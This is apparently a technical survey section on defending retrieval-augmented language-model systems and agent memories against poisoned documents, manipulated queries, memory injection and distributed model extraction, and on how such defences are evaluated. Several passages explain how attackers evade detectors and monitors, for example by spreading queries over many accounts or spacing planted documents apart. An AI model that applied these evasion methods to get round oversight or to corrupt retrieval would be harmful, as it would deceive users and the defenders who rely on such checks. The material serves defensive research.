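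AdvQDet was tested against seven attacks on five sets of images. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 90% of the time and needed an average of about 17,700 queries. AdvQDet detected 97% of the attacks within three queries and 99% within five, and none succeeded. It also stopped attackers who varied the size of their changes to make the queries less alike, a strategy that defeated two earlier detectors in 37% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack and the images.

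A shared history matters because an attacker can spread queries over fake accounts. This could evade an older method that compared each query only with the same user's last 50. The drawback is storage, which Wang and colleagues estimate at about 191 GB for 100 queries from each of a million users, or half that at lower precision. They measured 2.6 milliseconds to compare one query with a million stored embeddings at the lower precision. At that rate, comparing a query with all 100 million embeddings in their storage estimate would take roughly a quarter of a second, unless the defender used a faster, approximate search.

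Detecting attacks from repeated queries is harder in text search because honest users often repeat one another's searches. One person may also send several near-copies in a minute while correcting a typo or looking for better results. A text monitor would have to wait for an unusually long series of similar queries before raising an alarm, so it would detect attacks much more slowly than AdvQDet does with images. When AdvQDet detects a repeat, it can return the stored answer to the earlier query, so the attacker learns nothing new. In text search, that would give someone who had just fixed a typo the same poor results.

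Many attacks on retrieval also send no trial queries. GGPP and Medusa are computed on the attacker's own copies of models, so the system receives only the finished query. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap for images. Extraction attacks send many queries, but ALDEN is designed to choose topics that are far apart. This kind of monitor may work better against MINJA, whose attacker sends a series of similar queries.

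### Attackers who use many accounts

An attacker can also split a large campaign among accounts that each look ordinary. Khilar (2026) studied this problem in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, where the attackers copy a language model by training another model on its answers. The experiments cover the theft of models rather than document collections, but in both cases the defender must link accounts using only their queries.

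Khilar added campaigns of 50 accounts to real chatbot traffic. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none of them. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of each account's queries were natural, two of the three group monitors caught nothing, but the third still caught 50% to 96%. That monitor compares the direction in which accounts depart from normal topics, but not the distance.

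Ordinary users also act in groups, for example when a class works on the same homework, and this limits how reliably any such monitor can detect a campaign. Suppose an honest group whose queries look exactly like the campaign's is active in 20% of weeks. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability p also flags the honest group with probability p in each week the group is active, so it raises false alarms in at least 0.2p of all weeks. If the defender allows false alarms in only 1% of weeks, p can't be more than 5%.

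In one test, people ran a standard set of maths questions from ten accounts, as a customer might when evaluating a model, and the best monitor flagged them every week. A campaign that grew slowly also distorted the monitor's estimate of normal traffic, which cut detection from 98% to 32%.

The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the traffic in the main tests, far more than a large service would see. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably with an acceptable false-alarm rate. Payment or network records can help in such cases. One test assumed the defender already knew 30% of the attacker's accounts and the size of the campaign. Under those assumptions, using the similarity between accounts identified 96% to 100% of the attacker's accounts.

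## Making the retriever less sensitive to changed queries

Detectors and query checks leave the retriever unchanged, so any attack they miss works as well as before. A defender can also change the retriever so that a small change to a query moves its embedding less. Training can do this but gives no guarantee, while averaging over many randomly altered copies of an input can come with a proof. Both methods usually make the retriever less accurate on unmanipulated queries, and averaging also adds computation.

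### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a model while it learns and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. In image retrieval, each training example has three images: a query, a match and a mismatch. Let p be the distance from the query's embedding to the match and n the distance to the mismatch. The training loss is:

max(0, p − n + 0.2)

The loss reaches zero once the match is closer than the mismatch by 0.2. In each round of adversarial training, an inner search changes the pixels in small steps to make p − n as large as possible. An outer update then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the changed images.

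Suppose the distance to the match, p, is 0.5 and the distance to the mismatch, n, is 0.9. The loss is zero, so the model learns nothing. The inner search raises p to 0.8 and lowers n to 0.7, which raises the loss to 0.3. The outer update should now pull the match closer and push the mismatch away. But the model can also reduce the loss to about 0.2 by giving every image nearly the same embedding, which brings all distances close to zero. Changing the pixels then has almost no effect, but the model can no longer tell matches from mismatches.

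Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023) saw this collapse in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* when they used an ordinary inner search. The average distance between images fell sharply, and matches were no longer reliably closer than mismatches. Their method, CA-TRIDE, stops the search when a version of p − n that gives more weight to nearby images reaches about zero. At that point the loss is about 0.2, so the model gains nothing by collapsing. CA-TRIDE also alternates between changing the query and changing the other two images, because changing all three at once moves each embedding less.

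The table shows how often the nearest image was a correct match, before and after an attack on the query. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255. ACT and HM are earlier training methods.

| Training | Birds, clean / attacked | Cars, clean / attacked | Products, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9% / 0.0% | 63.2% / 0.0% | 62.9% / 0.0% |
| ACT | 27.5% / 11.1% | 43.4% / 16.3% | 47.5% / 21.2% |
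| HM | 34.9% / 17.9% | 60.2% / 30.3% | 46.8% / 39.1% |
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9% / 21.6% | 60.7% / 39.1% | 48.3% / 43.2% |

The loss of clean recall varies a lot between collections. CA-TRIDE lost only 2.5 percentage points on cars but 24 on birds, where the species look alike.

In another test, closer to the manipulated queries in this report, the attacker altered the query image to raise one randomly chosen picture, which started about halfway down the ranking. With ordinary training, the picture rose on average to the top 0.2% or higher. With CA-TRIDE, it rose on average only to 21% of the way down the ranking for birds, 24% for cars and 36% for products. A picture that low would usually stay out of a short list of results, but these averages don't rule out individual successes. CA-TRIDE did much worse against an attack called GTT, scoring 5 for birds and 14 for cars on a scale from 0 (the attack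 fully succeeded) to 100 (it had no effect).

Training a retriever on altered matches and mismatches can protect it from altered queries better than training it on altered queries. On the bird images, a model trained only on altered matches and mismatches scored 52 out of 100 against the attack that raises a chosen picture in the ranking, while one trained only on altered queries scored 36.

Adversarial training doesn't slow retrieval, but it makes training much slower. CA-TRIDE's inner search takes 16 steps per update, half as many as Tian and colleagues used for the two older methods.

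### Training on altered text

For text, a defender can train the retriever on misspelled queries while keeping the same passage as the right answer. A program can make the typos at random, so training doesn't require a search for the most damaging typo in each query. This should help with accidental misspellings, but random typos will rarely include the most damaging one, so an attacker who searches for it may still succeed.

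A defender can also train on passages that an attacker has already optimised, or add small continuous changes to the vectors that represent words inside the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, tested both on a reranker, a model that reads the query and each candidate document together and reorders the candidates. It doesn't compare separate embeddings as a dense retriever does, so the results are only a guide. The table shows how often four attacks on documents succeeded in the top-ten test:

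| Training | Query added to document | Collision text | PAT trigger | Synonyms (PRADA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Changes to word vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Passages attacked with PAT | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |

Collision text and PAT triggers are optimised strings that the attacker inserts into a document. Training on PAT passages hardly helped against PAT, but it more than halved PRADA's success. Changing the word vectors also helped against PRADA, but it made collision text more successful. The percentages are consistent with about 42 attacks per test, so the small difference for PAT amounts to one attack, while the rise for collision text amounts to about ten.

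Training on changed word vectors also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results fell from 0.871 to 0.826. A defender who uses this kind of training should test it against several attacks, because success against one is weak evidence of success against the others.

### A certificate from averaging

Adversarial training gives no assurance about attacks that nobody has tried. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, prove a limit that holds for every sufficiently small change to an image, whatever method the attacker uses. They replace the ordinary embedding h(x) of an image x with an average:

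g(x) = average of h(x + z)

Here z is Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each embedding h has length at most F, which is 1 for normalised embeddings. The proof has three steps.

Let d be the distance from the query's embedding g(x) to the nearest wrong image minus its distance to the nearest right one. If changing the query moves its embedding by less than d/2, a right image stays nearest, because the distance to the nearest right image grows by less than d/2 and the distance to any wrong image shrinks by less than d/2.

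**How far a change to the image can move it.** Suppose the changed image x′ is at distance r from x. Adding noise to each gives two overlapping clouds of images. The overlapping parts contribute equally to both averages and cancel out. The share of each cloud left over is 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Each leftover part contributes at most F times its share, so:

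‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ 2F × (2Φ(r/2σ) − 1)

**The safe radius.** The answer can't change if this bound is below d/2. Solving for r gives:

r < 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which come from half the margin, the two leftover parts, and the 2 in front of Φ. This matches the published formula.

Suppose the right image is at distance 0.60 from the query and the nearest wrong one is at 1.00. The margin d is 0.40, so the right image stays nearest if the query embedding moves by less than 0.20. With F = 1 and σ = 0.5, the bound on this movement reaches 0.20 at a radius of 2 × 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.55), or 0.126. For normalised embeddings, 0.63σd is a good approximation to the radius.

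The published margin compares image classes, for example two photos of one product against a photo of another. A search system usually has no class labels, but the proof also works if every stored item is its own class. The margin is then the gap between the first and second neighbours, and the certificate protects the exact top result.

The defender sees only the query that arrives, but can use its safe radius to draw conclusions about the original. If the query that arrives has a safe radius of 0.126 for its exact top result, any original image within that distance would have returned the same result.

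### What the certificate costs and covers

A computer can't average over every possible noise pattern, so RetrievalGuard samples some and subtracts an allowance for error from the margin. For embeddings of 128 numbers and a 1% chance of failure, the published formula gives these results in the worked example:

| Noisy copies of each image | Allowance | Margin left | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
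| 1,000 | 0.680 | None | None |
| 10,000 | 0.215 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 0.068 | 0.332 | 0.104 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.119 |

Wu and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took about three minutes per image on an older graphics card. They still couldn't certify about 4% of the images that had the right nearest neighbour, and with 10,000 copies they couldn't certify 14%. The system must also answer searches from the averaged embedding, so a defender can't keep searching with the ordinary retriever and run this only as an occasional test.

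Stored images could need less computation when the attacker can change only the query. Their vectors stay fixed, and the triangle argument works for any fixed vectors, including ordinary embeddings. The allowance also falls by about half because only the query's average is uncertain. But matching averaged queries to ordinary stored embeddings could lower accuracy, and the experiments don't test this.

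More noise gives larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so clean recall falls. Training the model on noisy images helped at every noise level tested, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

These radii are much smaller than the changes made by the attacks described earlier. The smallest budget tested for Medusa allows each value in an image to change by 2/255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so using that budget in full moves the image by a distance of 3.04. The margin between normalised embeddings can't exceed 2, so even with σ = 1 the safe radius can't exceed 1.35. RetrievalGuard at its tested noise levels therefore can't certify an image against an attack that uses the whole budget. CA-TRIDE offers no proof, but its tests allowed changes of up to 8/255 per value, a distance of 12.2 at the same image size.

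A monotone detector guarantees only that an entry must lose some similarity to evade it, whereas this certificate guarantees that the top result stays the same. However, the certificate doesn't flag attacks or show that the original result was trustworthy. If a planted image is already the nearest neighbour, the certificate protects that result too.

RetrievalGuard covers only the nearest neighbour, and Wu and colleagues leave longer lists to future work. The first step of the proof extends easily to these lists. For example, to keep a suspect item out of the top ten, the defender can set d to the suspect's distance minus the tenth result's distance. Keeping the whole list unchanged depends on the gap between the tenth and eleventh results, which is often very small.

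### Why words are harder to certify

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. A defender could average over noise added to the final query vector, but the certificate would then cover only small movements of that vector, and one new word can move it much further. Methods for text therefore average over random changes to words.

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes CertDR, a method that protects a reranker whose relevance scores run from 0 to 1. CertDR replaces every word in a document with a random choice from a set of similar words, repeats this many times and averages the scores.

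When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the sets for the old and new words overlap. If they share 95% of their members, most of the random copies are as likely as before. The most that a document's average score can rise is:

1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₑ

For each changed word, o is the smallest overlap between that word's set and the set of any synonym the attacker may use. Ten changed words with overlaps of 0.95 could raise the score by 0.40. CertDR certifies the top-k if document k's score exceeds document k + 1's by more than the score of any document below the top-k could rise.

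CertDR allows the attacker to change every word that has a listed synonym. MS MARCO passages average 58 words, and if all 58 had synonym overlaps of 0.95, a passage's score could rise by up to 0.95. Few score gaps between passages are that large. The limit is often lower because some words have no listed synonyms, but with BERT as the reranker, CertDR still certified the top result for only 14.0% of 200 passage queries and the top ten for 9.5%. For longer documents, the figures were 15.5% and 3.0%.

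Clean accuracy fell sharply. On the long documents, mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results fell from 0.443 to 0.364, and to 0.226 without training on randomly altered documents. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 random copies for each estimate, so reranking 100 documents with the same number of copies would take 100,000 model runs per search.

The results below don't show whether CertDR is a better defence than training on random synonyms. With no defence, PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the long documents it attacked. The figure was 57.0% with synonym training and 40.0% with CertDR, but the CertDR figure includes only queries that CertDR had certified. At the setting used, those were six of the 200 queries (3.0%).

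CertDR assumes a fixed query, so its certificate covers attackers who rewrite documents but not those who manipulate queries. Extending it to queries is harder because changing the query affects every document's score. The attacker's document could rise by the maximum amount while the k-th document falls by the same amount, so the gap between their scores would have to be twice as large. Queries are short, which gives an attacker fewer words to change, but replacing words at random would also damage their meaning more.

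### Hiding words at random

RobustMask hides a random selection of a document's words, scores what remains, and averages the scores over many such copies. It doesn't require a list of the attacker's synonyms. If a copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original document with the same positions hidden.

For a document of T words in which each copy leaves k visible, the chance that at least one of R changed words is visible is:

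Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k)/C(T, k)

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from T. For a passage of 58 words, the chances are:

| Words changed | 41 visible (about 30% hidden) | 6 visible (about 90% hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | 28% |
| 17 | Almost 100% | 89% |

The document's average score can rise by at most βΔ, where β is the average score of the copies in which a changed word is visible. If three words change, six words are visible, and β is 1, the score can rise by at most 0.28.

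Liu and colleagues give a different limit, αβΔ, where α is the probability of drawing one particular selection of visible words. This counts the selection probability twice, because Δ already includes it. With six of 58 words visible, α is about one in 40 million, so their limit is far too small. Their estimate of β is also unsafe because it uses the given document rather than the most damaging text an attacker could write. Setting β to 1 would avoid that problem.

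They report certifying over 20% of candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30% of the text. The printed algorithm uses the faulty limit, so these rates are too high unless the program used a different one. A defender shouldn't rely on them until someone recalculates them with βΔ.

The tests against actual attacks don't depend on the proof, and their results are better. With BGE, a dense retriever, hiding 60% of the words reduced the success rate of adding the query to a document from 97.6% to 14.3%, and PRADA's from 35.7% to 2.4%. Hiding 90% stopped every attack in the test. However, these attackers didn't design their changes to survive masking.

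The reranker lost little clean accuracy. On MS MARCO, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.343 to 0.341 with 60% of the words hidden, while CertDR's was 0.319. That comparison doesn't include BGE, so a defender would need to measure the loss on a dense retriever.

RobustMask averaged scores over 50 to 200 copies of each document, and the number of copies made little difference to accuracy. A reranker has to score these copies during each search. For a dense retriever that uses inner products, averaging the copies' embeddings gives the same result as averaging their scores, so the system could do that work once and store a single vector per document.

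Applying the method to queries would require encoding the copies at search time. It would also remove much of the meaning from a short query, since hiding half of a six-word query leaves three words. The certificate also handles inserted words poorly. Because it compares texts position by position, a GGPP prefix, which shifts every later word, counts as changing almost the whole query.

### Defences that alter or rerank documents

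Some related methods work with an existing retriever without retraining it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two that reduce the influence of optimised words in planted passages.

RAGPart splits each document into pieces, for example five, and embeds each piece. It then averages the embeddings of every possible group of three pieces, which gives ten vectors per document and so ten versions of the collection. The system searches each version separately and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

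If the attacker's words are in two of the five pieces, nine of the ten groups contain at least one affected piece, but only three contain both. The supporting theory assumes that one affected piece is too weak to get a group retrieved. If one is enough, the attacker can win the vote.

RAGMask first retrieves more documents than the system needs. It hides short stretches of each document in turn and removes any stretch that, when hidden, greatly lowers the document's similarity to the query. It then ranks the documents again.

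In a small test on Natural Questions with the Multilingual E5 retriever, a strong optimisation attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 0% with RAGPart and 2% with RAGMask. But both methods made it less likely that an ordinary search would return at least one relevant document:

| Retriever | No defence | RAGPart, groups of three | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% |
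| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% |

These losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that the defences preserve usefulness. RAGMask's actual loss may also differ from the reported figure, because the clean results list a mask length of one token and the main attack results list ten.

RAGPart needs ten times as many document vectors and comparisons in this setup. RAGMask needs no extra storage but encodes documents again during each search. Checking 20 documents of 200 tokens each, ten tokens at a time, would take 400 encodings. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method stops a false passage that naturally matches the question, such as one stating that Berlin is the capital of France.

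*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for fragile matches and leaves the text unchanged. It randomly drops words and parts of the encoder's computation, then calculates how the similarity score would respond to small changes in one layer of the encoder. It repeats this 20 times for each passage. If the responses vary widely, it lowers the passage's score, because optimised passages often depend on a few words that some repetitions remove.

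ProGRank reduced the share of answers that a language-model judge marked as attacked from 76–91%, depending on the dataset, to zero, averaged over three attacks. Attackers who adapted to ProGRank succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. The test used only 100 queries per dataset and 50 clean passages per query, so it doesn't establish how well the method works on a full collection.

Performance without an attack was mixed. On HotpotQA, the F1 score for answers fell from 0.440 to 0.304, and the answer score for MS MARCO fell from 0.235 to 0.202. Exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, but that result varied so much that the improvement may be due to chance. Yin and colleagues measured an average of 4.73 seconds per query, which is too slow for most interactive searches.

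All three methods look for weaknesses in the document, so they may help when a triggered query retrieves an optimised passage. They have much less to detect when GGPP or Medusa steers a query to a genuine document.

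## Judging and combining the defences

Researchers tested these defences against different attacks, on different collections and at different thresholds, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare. A defender choosing between them should run the same test on each defence, using the system's own documents and queries.

### A test procedure

1. Write down what the attacker can see and change.
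2. Run the attack as its designers specified, with the trigger in the query if it has one.
3. Calibrate on benign data that the rest of the test doesn't use.
4. Choose a false-positive rate, set the threshold to match it, and only then count the attacks caught.
5. Let the attacker study the defence and try again.
6. Measure retrieval on ordinary queries with the defence switched on.

For the first step, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know a model's internals, from black-box attackers, who don't. Grey-box attackers have partial access, such as use of the embedding service. An attacker's level of access can greatly affect how well a defence works. *TRIS* (2026) describes a three-layer filter for retrieved passages. Its default setting let 3.0% of black-box attacks succeed on Natural Questions, but the setting it recommends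 against white-box attackers still let 27.8% of their attacks succeed.

Adding the trigger made AgentPoison four times as successful in Gowda's tests, but running an attack as specified involves more than that. PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, plants five passages for each target question. Kumar and Sahaym found that its code puts the question at the start of every passage, while its published archive stores the passages without the question. Two teams could therefore both report results "against PoisonedRAG" after testing different texts.

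Calibration can fail when there is too little benign data. Kumar and Sahaym first fitted an outlier detector called DRS to 199 clean documents with 384-dimensional embeddings, and it flagged 94.5% of benign medical documents. When they used more documents than dimensions and set the threshold on a separate half of them, it flagged 3.5%. Across four collections, the corrected detector still flagged 10.3% of benign documents, although its target was 1%. A defender should measure the false-positive rate on fresh data, because it may be far from the target.

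Many strong results come from tests in which attackers ignored the defence. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a detector that caught every attack at a 1.5% false-positive rate when nobody adapted to it, and white-box attacks that raised document detectors' miss rates to as much as about 96%. Those figures concern different systems, but Kumar and Sahaym tested a single detector, which they trained themselves, under both conditions. It missed 3.0% of planted documents at first and 97.7% after an attacker rewrote them, using up to 500 test queries per document to learn which wordings passed.

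Rewriting a document can also push it out of the search results, so a tester should count an evasion only if the system still retrieves the document and the false claim is intact. In that experiment, the share of documents retrieved fell from 99% to 87%. After filtering, 85% of the rewritten documents still reached the language model, compared with 3% of the originals.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compare four answers to each question: with and without the attack, each with and without the defence. They found that defences sometimes introduce the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not given it. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions, and a defence prevents 30 of those successes but introduces five new ones. The attack's success rate falls from 40% to 15%, but this overall figure hides the five new errors.

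Some defences can do more harm than good. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) measures how much of the accuracy lost to an attack each defence recovers. RAGDefender, which looks for clusters of passages with similar words and embeddings, had negative recovery in at least one setting, meaning the system would have been more accurate without it. GLAD, which merges word-based and embedding-based signals into one score, was the only defence with positive recovery in every setting.

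### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one query in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 40% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate. In a million queries, it catches 40 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate queries, so only about one flagged query in 250 is an attack.

Catching more attacks barely helps, because even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. For half the alarms to be real at 40% detection, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.004%, or one honest query in 25,000. If a test on n honest queries produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.004% takes about 75,000 honest queries.

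AUROC is a poor guide here because it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones that no operator would accept. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.95 even though their scores are distributed differently. With detector A, attack and benign scores follow bell curves of equal width. With detector B, 90% of attacks score above every benign item, and the other 10% look exactly like benign items.

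| False-positive rate | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.004% | 5% | 90% |

Detector B would be useful on a busy search service and detector A would not, yet their AUROCs are identical.

AUROC also can't reveal a badly placed threshold, as Kumar and Sahaym's padded medical passages showed.

### Shortcuts in the test data

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) examines why so many filters report near-perfect results. It compares ten defences that inspect retrieved documents when a query arrives, none of which inspects the query itself for manipulation.

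The four collections were general knowledge, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts, and each contained between 21,000 and 34,000 documents. Each collection had 100 target questions, with 40 for training, 20 for calibration and 40 for testing. The retriever returned ten documents per question, and every defence judged the same ten.

The planted passages were easy to detect from the copied question or from their length. In the general collection, a filter that only checked whether a document contained the user's question had an AUROC of 1.000. In the medical collection, half of the planted passages had 42 words or fewer, well below the usual length of the abstracts, and a filter that only counted words also had an AUROC of 1.000. A defence that does well on such data may be detecting only these features.

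To test this, Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them, compared with 99% before. In this table, each cell gives the result with the copied question and then without it:

| Filter | AUROC | Planted passages missed | Benign documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question only | 1.000, 0.718 | 0%, 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |
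| RAGuard | 0.953, 0.758 | 19.1%, 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 0.773, 0.729 | 100%, 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| DRS | 0.539, 0.450 | 85.4%, 93.0% | 15.4%, 16.4% |
| RAGDefender | No score | 4.5%, 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | No score | 0%, 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's detector | 1.000, 0.990 | 1.5%, 11.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

RAGuard, which examines how predictable each half of a passage is and how well it matches the query, lost most of its effectiveness. Moving the threshold wouldn't restore that effectiveness, because its AUROC also fell. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would still miss 79.6% of the passages.

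Kumar and Sahaym's own detector seems to work, but they attribute this to the planted passages being short for that collection. When the attacker instead edited genuine passages to change one fact and matched their length to the collection, the detector missed 94.8% of them and its AUROC fell to 0.518. The retriever still returned 86% of those passages.

Kumar and Sahaym's detector missed 98.8% of the padded medical passages, but only 2.6% after they retrained it without document length as an input. The original detector had learned a shortcut, treating short documents as dangerous, so padding made the planted ones look safe.

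TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because they compare passages with one another, and PoisonedRAG's five passages for each question are still alike after the edit. They are alike partly because of how the attack was built. In a separate test with TrustRAG's published code, all five top results were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter returned no passages for 84. Such a test can hardly measure whether a filter distinguishes planted passages from legitimate ones, because most of the result lists contained only planted passages.

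The problem is common. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that eight used passages containing the target question. Another five used passages of unusual length or with repeated text. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate for the threshold they used.

The researchers' evidence is limited because they used only 40 test questions per collection, tested one retriever, and rebuilt most of the defences themselves. The two shortcuts predicted which collections would be easy, but the prediction was wrong for 40 of the 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. Defenders should therefore run the controls on their own data, removing the copied question in one test and matching the length in another.

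A filter for copied questions is still worth considering because it reduces clean accuracy so little. *CamoDocs* measured almost no loss on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and a loss of about 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on MS MARCO. The filter stops careless attackers, but others can avoid it by leaving the question out.

### Documents that look harmless one at a time

*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, August 2026) tests the opposite situation, in which a filter examines new documents and the attacker knows exactly how it works. The attacker plants ten documents around a target query. Each one passes the reference-query filter described earlier, and together they take all ten places in the results.

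Pathak and Sharma then added two checks on groups of new documents. One measures how similar the documents are to one another, and the other counts how often the same reference queries would retrieve several of them. The similarity check caught every group of very similar documents, so the attacker made the documents less similar.

Spreading out is cheap because of the geometry. Each document points towards the target query plus a sideways step of length δ in its own random direction. In 1,024 dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so a document's cosine with the query is about 1/√(1 + δ²). The cosine between two of the documents is about 1/(1 + δ²), which is the square of that. The documents therefore become less similar to one another faster than they lose similarity to the query:

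| Sideways step δ | Cosine with the query | Cosine with one another | Places taken undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

The cosines follow from the formulas, and the last column comes from one run of the experiment. A document needs a cosine of about 0.68 to enter the top ten, so some documents start to drop out at δ = 1.

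The attacker's best spread took an average of 4.5 of the ten places over five runs. That average did not change when Pathak and Sharma raised the false-positive rate allowed for the group checks to as much as 10%. It fell to zero only when the checks flagged every legitimate upload of several documents on one topic.

The figure of 4.5 varies between tests. It was 7.8 on a collection of general web pages. When Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the test for five encoders, it ranged from 7.6 to 9.3, with 8.8 for the encoder from the main test. The choice of reference queries and calibration data therefore matters a great deal, but the checks didn't keep the attacker out in any of these tests.

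It is less clear how much damage four or five planted documents do. In a test with a language model, the system repeated the attacker's claim for 88% of target queries, but the attacker's documents held all ten places and had to pass only the filter for single documents. Each consisted of the query's words followed by the same claim, so the similarity check would probably have caught them.

The detector that caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate runs after retrieval. It flags a result list when most of the documents are new and few different queries retrieve them. When a batch of new documents on a topic is genuine, many people's queries retrieve it. Pathak and Sharma tested the detector on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, with attackers who didn't adapt to it. They acknowledge that an attacker could try to evade it by adding documents slowly, targeting popular queries or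 sending fake queries to simulate demand.

### Combining checks

The simplest combination flags an item when any one check flags it. It catches at least as many attacks as the best single check but raises at least as many false alarms as the worst. Suppose three checks each catch 40% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate. If their decisions are independent, together they catch 78% of attacks and flag 3% of honest queries. With one attack in 10,000 queries, the share of alarms that are real attacks falls from one in 250 with a single check to one in 380 with all three. If all three checks catch the same attacks, detection stays at 40%, so adding checks of the same kind may add only false alarms.

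Flagging a query only when it fails all three checks has the reverse effect. Under the same assumption of independence, only one honest query in a million would trigger an alarm, but the checks would catch 6% of attacks. Real checks are rarely independent. For example, a query in a rare language could fail all of them.

Combining checks helps most when they use different information. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) warns that layers which all judge the retrieved passages as a group share a weakness. If an attacker supplies most of those passages, majority voting, outlier detection and agreement tests can fail together.

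*RAGuard* (2026) describes a two-layer system unrelated to the filter of that name above. One layer removes each passage in turn and checks whether the language model's answer changes. On its own, it reduced measured attack success to zero. The other layer, a retriever trained on attacks, still let 7.2% of attacks succeed. Adding the retriever to the first layer improved the ranking, raising the two reported scores from 0.259 and 0.176 to 0.314 and 0.215, a benefit that the attack success rate alone would not show.

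Two defences can also overlap. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a retrieval filter with and without a second defence that screens the language model's answers. The filter's benefit was 0.435 on its own but only 0.148 when combined with the answer screen, because the two stopped many of the same planted passages. The answer screen also continued to withhold some correct answers.

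*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) tests three components separately on a system that classifies network attacks. One component accounted for almost all of the effect on planted records, but the versions that included it scored slightly lower under attack than the undefended system. A component based on source trust had no effect on planted records.

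Adding a layer does not always improve the result. The third layer of *TRIS* looks for contradictions with what the language model learned in training, so it sometimes discards accurate passages. By default, it therefore runs only when the first two layers disagree. This also saves time, and the same rule suits other slow checks, such as paraphrasing. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that perplexity and Mahalanobis filters were not enough against its attack, and that defences were most effective when they also limited how much any one passage could influence the language model.

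A defender should test all the checks together, then remove one at a time and repeat the test. This shows which checks contribute nothing or only add false alarms.

### MEMSAD's perfect composite

Gowda reports that a composite defence caught every planted entry from all three memory attacks with no false positives. The defence rejects a new entry if any of three checks flags it: MEMSAD, a watermark check or a proactive check. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the defender puts into every legitimate entry, so an entry without it looks suspicious. The proactive check compares the new entry with 16 prepared queries.

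These are the true-positive rates from Gowda's main test. The last column follows from the rates for MEMSAD and the proactive check, which together catch at least as much as the better of the two and at most the sum of both.

| Attack | Watermark | MEMSAD | Proactive | Reported composite | Possible rate without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
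| MINJA | 100% | 40% | 7% | 100% | 40% to 47% |
| InjecMEM | 100% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 60% to 80% |

The watermark caught everything by itself, so the composite was bound to do the same. But in this simulation, planted entries never carried the watermark. In a real agent, MINJA's attacker gets the agent to save the planted entry, so the agent would presumably watermark it. Gowda acknowledges that the watermark fails without warning in this situation.

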